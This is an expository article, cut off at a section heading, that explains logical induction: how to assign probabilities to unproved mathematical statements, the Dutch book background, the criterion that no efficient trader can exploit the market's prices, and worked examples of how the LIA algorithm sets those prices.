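# Logical induction: assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved

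## Why probability theory cannot describe doubt about mathematics

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a person or program with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices at which others may bet with the reasoner. Its central demand is, roughly, that no bettor with a reasonably fast program should make unlimited money from those prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper describes an algorithm that meets this demand, though it is far too slow to use, and derives from the demand many theorems about how such a reasoner learns.

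Mathematicians often have opinions about how likely an unproved statement is to be true. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound. This made the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, seem more likely. Probability theory has a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, Bayes' theorem, but it cannot be used to work out how much more likely the conjecture became, as a much smaller example shows.

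### A digit of pi

We can know a computer's program without knowing its output. If the output depends on a coin toss that we did not see, no amount of thinking will tell us how the coin fell, and somebody has to look. But the program might instead compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. If we have never worked that out ourselves, we can resolve our doubt by thinking for longer, without observing anything. This second kind of doubt is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Most practical doubts involve both kinds.

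Now let S be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose for the moment that S is true. Then:

1. S is a truth of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies S.
2. If A implies B, the laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(S).

Anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must therefore be certain of S. If S is false, the same two lines apply to its negation, so Pr(S) must be 0. Either way, the laws of probability allow only 0 or 1, which rules out the 10% that a sensible person would give before computing the digit.

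Line 2 requires, for example, that a die be at least as likely to land on an even number as on a six, because six is even. The rule covers every implication, including those that nobody has discovered, so ordinary probability theory assumes *logical omniscience*, which means that a reasoner who obeys it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Most formal accounts of knowledge make the same assumption, as Aaronson observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, although a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. The essay opens with a remark by Alan Turing, who thought it a fallacy to suppose that all the consequences of a fact come to mind as soon as the fact does.

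### The bookmaker who knows one more theorem

There is a famous argument for keeping the offending rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti, who identified a person's degree of belief in a statement with the price at which the person would buy or sell a bet on it. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee one side a loss. A supplement in the same encyclopedia gives the simplest case. Somebody believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells this person a one-dollar bet on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the person is certain to lose two cents.

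The Dutch book theorem generalises the case. The axioms of probability require that every probability lie between 0 and 1, that logical truths get 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible statements add up. A bookmaker can guarantee a win against anyone whose prices break one of these axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the axioms are safe from a guaranteed loss, at least against finite sets of bets. De Finetti called such prices *coherent*. People usually conclude that rational degrees of belief are coherent.

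Suppose a person who has not computed the digit of pi offers to buy or sell bets that pay a dollar if S is true, at 10 cents each. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 buys a bet for 10 cents and collects a dollar. Had it been any other digit, the bookmaker would have sold the bet and kept the 10 cents. The bettor's loss counts as sure, since the digits of pi could not have been different. Yet nobody could have pointed out a mistake by the bettor without doing the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues follow Ellery Eells, who concluded in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense. A bettor would therefore have to know every logical fact to be safe from all bookmakers.

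How much this damages the argument depends on what "sure" means. If a sure loss must be foreseeable, then someone who gives positive probability to an undiscovered contradiction does not face one, because nobody yet knows enough to foresee the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a person who has no idea whether a sentence is true, when it is in fact a logical truth. Pricing a bet on the sentence at one half exposes this person to a certain loss, while recklessly pricing it at 1 does not. Still, one half seems the more reasonable state of mind, and I think most readers would agree that the betting test conflicts with good judgment here.

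Requiring certainty only about the tautologies of propositional logic, the sentences that are true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone, reduces the omniscience that the axiom demands but does not remove it. S is not a tautology in this sense, so the weaker axiom allows a probability of 10%. But the informed bookmaker still takes the bettor's money, and even tautologies can be impractical to prove. For example, the statement that 1,001 pigeons do not fit into 1,000 holes with at most one to a hole is a tautology when written out in full. A person sees at a glance that the pigeons do not fit, but Aaronson reports that large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to prove statements of this family.

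### Proofs, programs and time

Any repair has to specify what a reasoner can find out, and how fast, which takes a few notions from logic and computer science.

A *theory* is a set of axioms from which one proves statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Logicians can write claims about programs or the digits of pi as sentences of arithmetic, so PA can prove claims such as "the program prints 0". A theory refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. An *independent* sentence is one that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that PA has such sentences if it is consistent.

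Something is *computable* if a program can produce it in a finite time, however long. A program can list all proofs, so it will eventually find a proof of every provable sentence. But Alonzo Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly sort all sentences into provable, refutable and independent. So while a search has not found a proof, there is in general no way to tell whether the proof is long or does not exist.

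Even for sentences that have proofs, a computable problem can take too long to solve in practice. Aaronson discusses a problem that Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can do this by checking all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, but with n at 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Computer scientists therefore use a stricter standard, *polynomial time*, which requires that the number of steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers meets this standard because it takes about n² steps. The reverse task is to split an n-digit number into its prime factors, and the fastest method that Aaronson gives for it is not polynomial, since the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to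 the power of the cube root of n.

### Attempts before 2016

The difficulty with omniscience dates back at least to I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which has a short section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems. Good calls a body of beliefs reasonable if reasoning from it leads to no contradiction, and he proposes to presume it reasonable until one emerges. This makes some allowance for limited reasoners, who may not have found the contradictions in their beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good with an early weakening of coherence. But his theory starts from subjective judgments, so a person must supply the initial probabilities, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would construct a generally applicable objective theory.

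Ian Hacking took up the Dutch book argument in his 1967 article *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. Its summary describes a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. (The statistician Leonard Savage asked in the same year for a probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking.) Hacking weakened both the Dutch book test and the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so that the rule applies to a reasoner only once the implication from A to B has been proved. By this standard, the bettor may price S at 10 cents, and losing to a bookmaker who has done the computation does not show that the bettor is irrational.

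Hacking's proposal also lets the bettor price S at 3 cents or at 99. Paul Christiano's proposal in the 2014 technical report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* has the same gap. Garrabrant and colleagues object that both relax the rule until a proof arrives but leave open what the probabilities should be before then, when one suspects a connection and cannot yet show it. Eells had found further flaws in Hacking's solution. Still, Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own 2016 approach as close to Hacking's in spirit.

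Other researchers described the beliefs of a reasoner that has finished thinking. In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what coherence means for probabilities over all the sentences of a logical language. Theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and a statement never gets a lower probability than one that implies it. He also required that, as the reasoner sees more and more instances of a claim "for every x, ...", until it has seen them all, its probability for the claim should approach 1. Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther also argued for this second requirement, and in 2013 they defined a probability distribution over sentences with many attractive properties. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in the same year that no program can compute it, even approximately.

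Demski's own 2012 proposal does better in that respect. It is a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before any evidence comes in, and it ranges over whole theories. It gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and a program can approximate it ever more closely. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted its framework. But approximating a sound final state is a weak guarantee. Suppose a program's output on the input 7 is still unknown, and one sentence states that it is 0 and another that it is 1. A reasoner could give both sentences 100% until the program stops, then correct itself, and still have flawless beliefs in the limit. The guarantee does not require the reasoner to use the fact, obvious beforehand, that the two sentences exclude each other.

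### Right in the end, useless until then

A very simple method shows how little the limit guarantees. A program lists proofs day after day. It gives every sentence probability one half until it finds a proof or refutation, then changes the probability permanently to 1 or 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) mentions a variant that starts every sentence at 0 and ends up giving 1 to all provable sentences and no others.

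The method is computable. If the theory is consistent, the method also eventually gives the right answer for each sentence that the theory proves or refutes, and that answer never changes. Until then, a reasoner who bets at the method's probabilities can be made to lose money with certainty. Consider the ten statements "the 87,653rd digit of pi is 0", "... is 1", and so on up to 9. The method assigns each a probability of one half, so the reasoner would pay a bookmaker $5 for ten bets, exactly one of which will pay $1. The bookmaker doesn't need to compute the digit, only to know that it is one of the ten. The variant that starts at 0 does no better, because the bookmaker can take all ten bets for nothing and collect the dollar.

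The method also takes no account of patterns in earlier results. Suppose a program has printed an even number on each of its first million runs, and the reasoner has verified them all. The probability that the next output is even remains one half until somebody computes it. If later outputs take longer and longer to compute, the method gives no useful estimate just when one would be worth having. Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove keep probability one half forever, so the probabilities are inconsistent even in the limit. Suppose the theory rules out no combination of truth and falsehood for two sentences A and B. Then "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither A nor B" all keep probability one half, and the probabilities of these four mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

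### Outpacing deduction

There was still no standard that a program could meet for its beliefs while it is still working out an answer. Aaronson's essay suggests where to find one. He proposes describing what people know by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly, rather than by single questions in isolation. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1591, but fewer could name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers carry the same information. Treating each question as part of a family explains the difference, since there is a fast method for multiplying numbers and no known fast method for factoring them.

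Aaronson admits that this suggestion has a limitation. Polynomial time describes how effort grows with the size of a problem, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to a problem of fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is formally no obstacle because the number is a constant. He replies that the growth rate has rarely been misleading in practice.

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor name Aaronson's arguments as one of their inspirations. They weakened the Dutch book test, as Hacking and Eells had wanted, by limiting the bookmaker to betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can construct. All five worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which had also published Christiano's report. They were partly motivated by wanting a theoretical model for AI systems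 that must reason about the behaviour of programs, including themselves. A shorter conference version of their paper, without the proofs, followed in 2017.

In "Logical Induction", the reasoner receives theorems from a slow source that works through proofs mechanically. Well before the proofs arrive, it has to assign high probabilities to the sentences that the source will eventually prove and low ones to those it will refute. The paper lists seventeen desirable properties of such a reasoner, collected from the earlier literature, but the reasoner was designed to satisfy only two of them. A program must be able to compute the probabilities, and no bookmaker with an efficient strategy may win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a fixed amount.

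## The logical induction criterion: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The requirement that no efficient trader win unlimited money needs an exact definition, and the hard part is deciding how to score the bets. A bet on a horse race pays out when the race ends, but a bet on an independent sentence never pays out, because the sentence can be neither proved nor refuted. A bet on a hard theorem may stay open for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore treat bets as shares, so that on any day one can work out what a trader's holdings might be worth.

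### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, the reasoner publishes a *price* Pₙ(A), between $0 and $1, for every sentence A of a formal language, such as the language of PA. A share of A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at that price with anyone who wants to trade. The *market* is the sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, which must be computable. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, likewise describes sentences as stocks whose prices change while a slow process reveals theorems.

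Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a person filling in a large spreadsheet, with one row for each sentence and a new column each day. They want the beliefs written out because it is otherwise hard to say what somebody believes. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count when the row of ones is long, and it is unclear whether they knew the answer before counting. The spreadsheet avoids this question by defining the reasoner's beliefs today as whatever today's column contains.

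A *deductive process*, which is separate from the market, supplies the theorems. It is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on day n and never withdraws any, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, though many take a very long time.

A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the logical connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". For example, no plausible world makes both A and "not A" true. But a plausible world can be mathematically impossible. On day 1, some plausible worlds make the 87,653rd digit of pi both a 3 and a 7, because the rules for the connectives don't prevent "the digit is a 3" and "the digit is a 7" from both being true. Those worlds remain plausible until the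 process has released theorems that exclude them. In the standard example, the worlds that stay plausible on every day are exactly the ones consistent with PA.

The standard is this loose because the reasoner has to be able to apply it. No program can tell in general whether a world is consistent with PA. But any bettor's holdings involve only finitely many sentences, so a program can check every assignment of true and false to them against the finite list Dₙ, as in a truth table.

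### What a trader may do

Suppose that on some day "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. Call these sentences A, B and C. Somebody with a grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach might buy four shares of A, sell three of B and sell one of C. Selling shares that one does not own is allowed, and the seller then owes $1 a share if the sentence is true. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47, so the complete trade, cash included, is

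−2.47 + 4A − 3B − C.

The trade's value in a given world is calculated by counting each true sentence as 1 and each false one as 0. Once the process has released A, the trade is worth $1.53 in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 where it is true. Before that, its lowest value is −$6.47, in a plausible world where A is false and B and C are both true. Every trade is worth zero at the market's own prices when it is made, so a trader gains only where those prices differ from the truth values in a plausible world.

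The numbers of shares can depend on the prices. A *trading strategy* for day n has the form

Tₙ = x₁·(A₁ − Pₙ(A₁)) + … + xₖ·(Aₖ − Pₙ(Aₖ)).

Each bracket stands for buying one share at the day's price, and each x is a formula that gives the number of shares, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formulas may contain fixed fractions and the prices of any sentences up to and including day n, combined by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and a form of division, 1/max(1, y), that never divides by zero. For example, the formula max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)) gives an order for 0.3 shares if A cost 50 cents on day 6 and B costs 20 cents on day 7, and an order for none if A was cheaper. These operations are all continuous, so a slight change in a price never makes the order jump.

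A *trader* is a sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, … of trading strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if some program, given n, writes down Tₙ in a number of steps at most polynomial in n. If the limit is n², for instance, the program has a million steps on day 1,000 and four million on day 2,000. The program only has to write the strategy's formulas, because the market supplies the prices that go into them.

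### The criterion

After n days a trader holds the sum of its trades, T₁ + … + Tₙ. Every world W that is plausible on day n gives these holdings a worth, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). Now collect all such values, over all days and over all the worlds plausible on each day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount, such as $50, in any plausible world, while its possible winnings have no limit.

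A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is a *logical inductor*. In slides from August 2016, where the name is "Garrabrant inductor", Garrabrant and colleagues write the criterion as an implication. For every efficiently computable trader,

lowest plausible worth > −∞ ⇒ highest plausible worth < +∞.

An efficient trader with a chance of unlimited winnings in a market that meets the criterion must therefore also risk unlimited debt, judging by what is known at the time. The criterion is defined relative to a deductive process, because the process determines which worlds are plausible. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion.

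### A theorem at half price

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has paid $49.50 for 99 shares. These are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its lowest worth is −$49.50. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so after n days the trader holds n shares worth $1 each, for which it paid n/2 dollars. Its gain is therefore n/2 dollars, which is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its gain grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds $49.50. A later release date would increase the maximum loss, but it would still be finite.

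Now suppose the reasoner raises the price to $1 on day 1,000,000 and keeps it there. The trader has won almost $500,000 by then, but it will win nothing more from this sentence, so it does not exploit the market. The criterion allows a reasoner to lose any finite amount.

### Two shares that never pay out

Let A and B be sentences independent of PA such that PA proves "A or B". B could be the negation of A, but in general both may be true. Suppose that on some day a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten of each for a total of $5.

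| World | Value of the shares | Worth after subtracting the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | +$15 |
| Exactly one of them true | $10 | +$5 |
| Both false | $0 | −$5 |

When the process releases "A or B", the last row drops out, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining plausible world. But PA proves neither A nor B, so the shares never pay out. If the market keeps offering the same prices and the trader repeats the purchase daily, its worth eventually exceeds any limit in every plausible world. By the definition, this trader exploits the market, even though its cash balance falls by $5 a day forever.

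The criterion judges a trader's holdings by their worth in plausible worlds, not only by the money the trader actually collects. If only collected money counted, a reasoner could hold contradictory beliefs about independent sentences forever without being exploited. For example, the simple method that leaves every undecided sentence at one half can price four mutually exclusive possibilities at 50 cents each forever, although exactly one of the four is true in any plausible world. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $2 and owe exactly $1, gaining $1 every day.

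### A sentence and its double negation

In propositional logic A and "not not A" always have the same truth value, but nothing stops a reasoner from giving them different prices. Let d be the price of "not not A" minus the price of A on day n, and consider the strategy

Tₙ = d·(A − Pₙ(A)) − d·(not not A − Pₙ(not not A)).

If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 60 cents, then d is 0.2. The trader buys 0.2 shares of A for 8 cents, sells 0.2 shares of "not not A" for 12 cents and keeps 4 cents. The two holdings cancel whether or not A is true. If "not not A" is cheaper, d is negative and the same formula buys it and sells A. The profit is d² dollars in either case, so the trader can never lose. It doesn't need to know what A says or have any theorem from the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from older methods of combining experts, in which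 each expert has to predict the world. Here, a trader can improve the prices by noticing one kind of inconsistency and ignoring everything else.

If the gap between the prices stays at 20 cents, this trader earns 4 cents a day and exploits the market. If the gap halves every day, it earns 4 cents, then 1 cent, then a quarter of a cent, for a total of about 5.3 cents, so it does not exploit the market. But a second trader could multiply the same orders by 1, 4, 16 and so on, which an efficient program can compute, and earn 4 cents every day at no risk. The criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, so closing the gap in the long run, even at this rate, is not enough.

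### Why losses must have a floor

Without the requirement that losses be bounded, no market could meet the criterion. Suppose one trader buys a share of an independent sentence every day while another sells one. If the price on some day is p, the buyer gains 1 − p in worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains p in worlds where it is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever. The two gains add up to $1 a day, so whatever the prices are, at least one of these traders has a possible worth that grows without limit. The trader can achieve this without finding a mistake in the prices, because nothing limits how much it may lose.

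The floor also rules out some strategies that profit on every sale. Suppose that the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. When it buys the third batch, it has $22 in earlier profits and spends $400, so in a plausible world where the sentence is false it is $378 in debt. Each later batch takes it further into debt, without limit, so by definition this trader doesn't exploit the market. A trader that never holds more than one share does exploit it, because it makes 20 cents on every swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk. Many proofs about logical inductors need to limit a trader's risk in this way.

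The floor applies in every plausible world, so traders get no credit for knowledge that the deductive process has not confirmed. Suppose a trader has a private method for generating hard theorems and buys a share of a new one each day at 50 cents. If the proofs arrive ever more slowly, unproved shares may pile up while they are all still worthless in some plausible worlds, and the trader's lowest worth may then have no lower bound. To exploit the market, the trader must limit its purchases until earlier ones have proofs. It then profits more slowly, but repeating any fixed profit forever is still enough to exploit the market.

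### Why orders must be continuous

Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence if its price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one, so that it trades at every price. Arithmetic contains sentences that are true exactly when their own price on a given day is below 50 cents. On these sentences, the trader makes at least 50 cents a share whatever price the reasoner chooses. By trading on a new sentence of this kind each time the last one was settled, it would exploit every market.

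The definition therefore requires orders to be continuous in the prices. A permitted substitute for the rule, at a price of p dollars, is to order

max(−1, min(1, 10·(0.5 − p)))

shares. This buys one share at 40 cents or less, half a share at 45 cents and none at 50 cents, and it sells one share at 60 cents or more. Because the order passes smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader stays out, and the algorithm that sets the prices depends on this. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the restriction to seeing the prices with only finite precision. Traders give up very little in most cases, since they can make the transition as narrow as they like. The double-negation strategy was continuous to begin with, because its orders shrink to nothing as the two prices meet.

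### Why polynomial time, and whose time

The criterion applies only to traders that run in polynomial time. The market has to be computable, but the criterion does not limit how long the reasoner may take to set each day's prices. In fact, a logical inductor has to be slower than the traders it withstands. For the same reason, the criterion has to limit the traders somehow, because no computable market could withstand every computable trader.

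Polynomial time is mostly a convenient choice. An efficient program can call another one many times and still be efficient. This matters for traders that keep to a budget, because their orders depend on what they bought before. The program for day n may have to write out the trades of all the previous days again, which can raise its running time from n² steps to something more like n³. Both are polynomial, so the trader still counts as efficient, but a fixed limit of n² steps could disqualify it. The drawback is that a trader whose program needs n¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as efficient, though nobody could run it.

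In the 2017 version of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues remark that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. One could admit only traders that run in linear time, meaning that their number of steps grows in proportion to n. The reasoner would then have fewer opponents and could run faster, but the criterion would require it to learn fewer patterns. A larger class of traders would have the opposite effect. One could also restrict traders to simpler formulas for their orders, or hide the prices and let traders only draw random truth values with the probabilities that the prices express. Each choice gives a different standard of good reasoning, and the theorems proved for polynomial-time traders may not all hold under it.

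### The Dutch book condition, weakened

The classical condition applies to a single list of prices. A bookmaker who knows one more logical fact than the bettor, such as the 87,653rd digit of pi, can exploit those prices.

Restricting the bookmaker to efficient programs would not solve this on its own. Any single fact can be built into a program in advance, so a trader that has the digit stored counts as efficient no matter how long the digit took to compute. The reasoner is protected because finite losses do not matter. The informed trader can buy shares at 10 cents every day until the deductive process settles the digit, but if the reasoner then moves the price to $1, the trader's winnings stop at a finite sum. To win without limit, a trader needs either a mistake that the reasoner never corrects or an endless supply of new mistakes. The time limit matters only in the second case, because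 no program can store infinitely many answers.

The new condition is stricter in one respect. A classical bookmaker has to be certain of winning, whereas a trader exploits the market if its possible winnings are unlimited and its possible losses are limited. For example, a trader might spend a total of one dollar on ever cheaper shares of a sentence that the process never refutes. If the number of shares it holds grows without limit, it has exploited the market, even if it never recovers the dollar.

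The drawback of this weakening is that a logical inductor's first million price lists could contain anything, including a price of $1 for both a sentence and its negation, because a trader can win only a finite amount in finitely many days. No finite record of prices is therefore enough to determine whether a market meets the logical induction criterion, whereas coherence can be checked, at least in principle, from a single day's prices.

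## How the algorithm sets its prices

LIA, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, meets the logical induction criterion for any deductive process. Each day it combines the orders of a growing list of traders into one order. It then searches for prices at which that order can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their slides that the traders end up mostly trading with each other and get little of the reasoner's money.

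The program has three parts. *MarketMaker* sets prices against a single trader. *Budgeter* stops a trader from losing more than a given sum. *TradingFirm* uses Budgeter to combine all efficient traders into the single trader that MarketMaker sets prices against.

### One trader and one sentence

Suppose a trader is interested in only one sentence and orders S(p) shares of it at price p. The reasoner knows the formula S before it has to name a price. Since S is continuous, there are three cases:

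- If S(p) is zero at some price, the reasoner chooses that price, and the trader orders nothing.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, the reasoner chooses $1. A share never pays more than $1, so the buyer cannot gain.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, the reasoner chooses $0. A seller who receives nothing cannot gain either.

No other case exists, because a continuous order cannot switch from buying to selling without passing through zero.

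Vovk, Takemura and Shafer published this argument in *Defensive Forecasting* in 2005. In their game, a forecaster gives probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events, and a skeptic bets against them. Before each forecast, the skeptic must announce a continuous rule for the size of the bet. The forecaster can then ensure that the skeptic's capital never grows, whatever happens. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, which extends the result beyond yes-or-no events, explains that the method is called defensive because the forecaster is defending himself against the skeptic.

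The forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the events, and whether the forecasts are useful depends on the skeptic. If the skeptic only tests whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the forecaster can pass by announcing 1 whenever events have so far happened more often than forecast, and 0 whenever they have happened less often. The errors cancel almost perfectly, but the forecasts are useless. A more demanding skeptic might grow rich unless events forecast at about 30% happen about 30% of the time, so forecasts that keep this skeptic from growing rich must have that property. LIA uses the same idea with a far more demanding opponent, which includes every efficient trader.

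### Several sentences at once

With one sentence, a program can find the right price by repeated halving. If the trader would buy at 50 cents, the price is too low, so the program discards the lower half of the range and tries the middle of what remains. With several sentences, halving does not work, because the trader's order for one sentence may depend on the price of another.

For example, suppose a trader's strategy assumes that exactly one of A and B is true and that each is equally likely. If their prices are a and b, the trader orders b − a shares of A and 1 − a − b shares of B. The reasoner therefore can't set either price independently of the other.

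The proof in the 2016 paper uses a rule for adjusting prices. It raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares that the trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number that the trader wants to sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as the paper notes, but it works. The rule leaves a price unchanged only if the trader orders no shares of that sentence, buys them at $1 or sells them at $0, and the trader cannot gain in any of these cases. The reasoner therefore needs a *fixed point*, a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged for every sentence at once.

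The possible prices of two sentences, A and B, form a square, with the price of A along one side and the price of B along the other. Three sentences give a cube, and more sentences give a higher-dimensional cube. The adjustment rule moves each point of the square to a point in the same square. If this movement is continuous, meaning that points close enough together stay close together, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one point, and so one pair of prices, unchanged. The same holds for the cubes.

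In the example, the rule moves (a, b) to (b, 1 − a), which turns the square by 90 degrees about its centre. The fixed point is the centre, where each sentence has a price of 50 cents. But applying the rule repeatedly does not lead there. Starting from 90 and 50 cents, the prices become 50 and 10, then 10 and 50, then 50 and 90, and then 90 and 50 again. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not give a way to find it.

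The theorem also applies only if prices are bounded, which is why *Market Logic I*, an essay on a more general kind of market, requires them to be. Suppose a trader orders one share at any price. If prices are capped at $1, the rule has a fixed point at that price, but without a cap it would keep raising the price forever.

### What MarketMaker computes

MarketMaker takes as input the day number, a trading strategy for that day and the price lists of all earlier days. It returns a finite list of prices for the sentences in the strategy, and every other sentence gets a price of 0.

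The prices have to be fractions so that the program can write them down, but an exact fixed point may not consist of fractions. For example, if a trader orders 0.5 − p² shares at price p, the order is zero only when p is the square root of one half (0.7071…), which is not a fraction. MarketMaker therefore accepts prices that are nearly right. On day n, it chooses prices at which the trader's order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. This limit is 50 cents on day 1 and less than a tenth of a cent on day 10. In the example, a price of 70 cents leaves an order for 0.01 shares, which can gain at most 0.3 cents. That is within the limit through day 8, but the limit on day 9 is just under 0.2 cents, so MarketMaker must find a closer price, such as 0.707 dollars.

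The algorithm finds suitable prices by trying every finite list of fractions in turn. For each list, it uses the strategy's formulas to work out the orders at those prices, then calculates what the trade would be worth under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. It returns the first list that keeps the gain within the allowance of 2⁻ⁿ under every assignment. The search always ends because the trader gains nothing at the exact fixed point and the orders are continuous, so any list of fractions close enough to that point keeps the gain below 2⁻ⁿ.

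The daily allowances of $½, $¼, $⅛ and so on add up to less than $1 however many days pass, so a trader who faces MarketMaker every day never has holdings worth more than $1. If the allowance were fixed at one cent a day, the trader's holdings could eventually grow past any limit. The $1 limit applies in every world, including worlds that make both a sentence and its negation true, so MarketMaker needs no theorems from the deductive process.

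### Two traders who disagree

Suppose that one trader orders 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and another orders 0.3 − p. The combined order counts the first trader with weight ½ and the second with weight ¼:

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p.

The traders' combined weighted order is zero at p = 0.633. This price is a weighted average of 80 cents, where the first trader neither buys nor sells, and 30 cents, where the second neither buys nor sells, with the first price counting twice as much. At 63.3 cents, the first trader's weighted order is to buy one twelfth of a share and the second's is to sell one twelfth.

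| The sentence is | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| true | gains 3.1 cents | loses 3.1 cents |
| false | loses 5.3 cents | gains 5.3 cents |

The reasoner neither wins nor loses. But MarketMaker has limited only the two traders' combined winnings, so either can still win from the other. If a new sentence of this kind comes up every day, and each one turns out to be true and the deductive process releases it overnight, the first trader wins from the second every day. Their combined winnings stay at zero, but the first trader's winnings grow without limit, so that trader exploits the market. To prevent this, LIA has to limit how much the second trader can lose.

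### Keeping a trader within its budget

Budgeter takes as input a budget of b dollars, a trader's strategies up to day n, the prices of all earlier days and the theorems released so far. It returns a strategy for day n, which is the trader's own order or a scaled-down version of it. The calculation has two steps:

1. Budgeter checks whether, on any earlier day, the trader's original orders added up to a worth of −b dollars or less in some world that was plausible that day. If so, it returns an empty order. This is permanent, even if the deductive process later rules that world out.
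2. Otherwise, Budgeter works out, for each plausible world, how much of the budget the trader has left, including earlier gains. If today's order could lose more than that in some plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until it cannot.

Today's possible loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet set, so Budgeter returns a formula that contains those prices as unknowns. Budgeter shrinks the order with the permitted operation 1/max(1, y), which keeps the order continuous in those prices.

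Suppose each of the two traders has a budget of $1. If we ignore the weights, the second trader sells a third of a share at 63.3 cents each day and loses 12.2 cents. After eight days it has lost 98 cents. On day 9, Budgeter cuts the second trader's order to about a fifth of its original size, the price rises to about 75 cents, and the trader loses the rest of its dollar. From day 10 the second trader is out of the market and the price is 80 cents. The first trader orders nothing at that price, so its winnings stop at 50 cents.

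LIA learns as traders who bet badly run out of money, which moves its prices. In this small market the price would stay at 80 cents, although every sentence has turned out to be true. It would move towards $1 only if a third trader were willing to buy these sentences at any price below $1.

### Infinitely many traders in one

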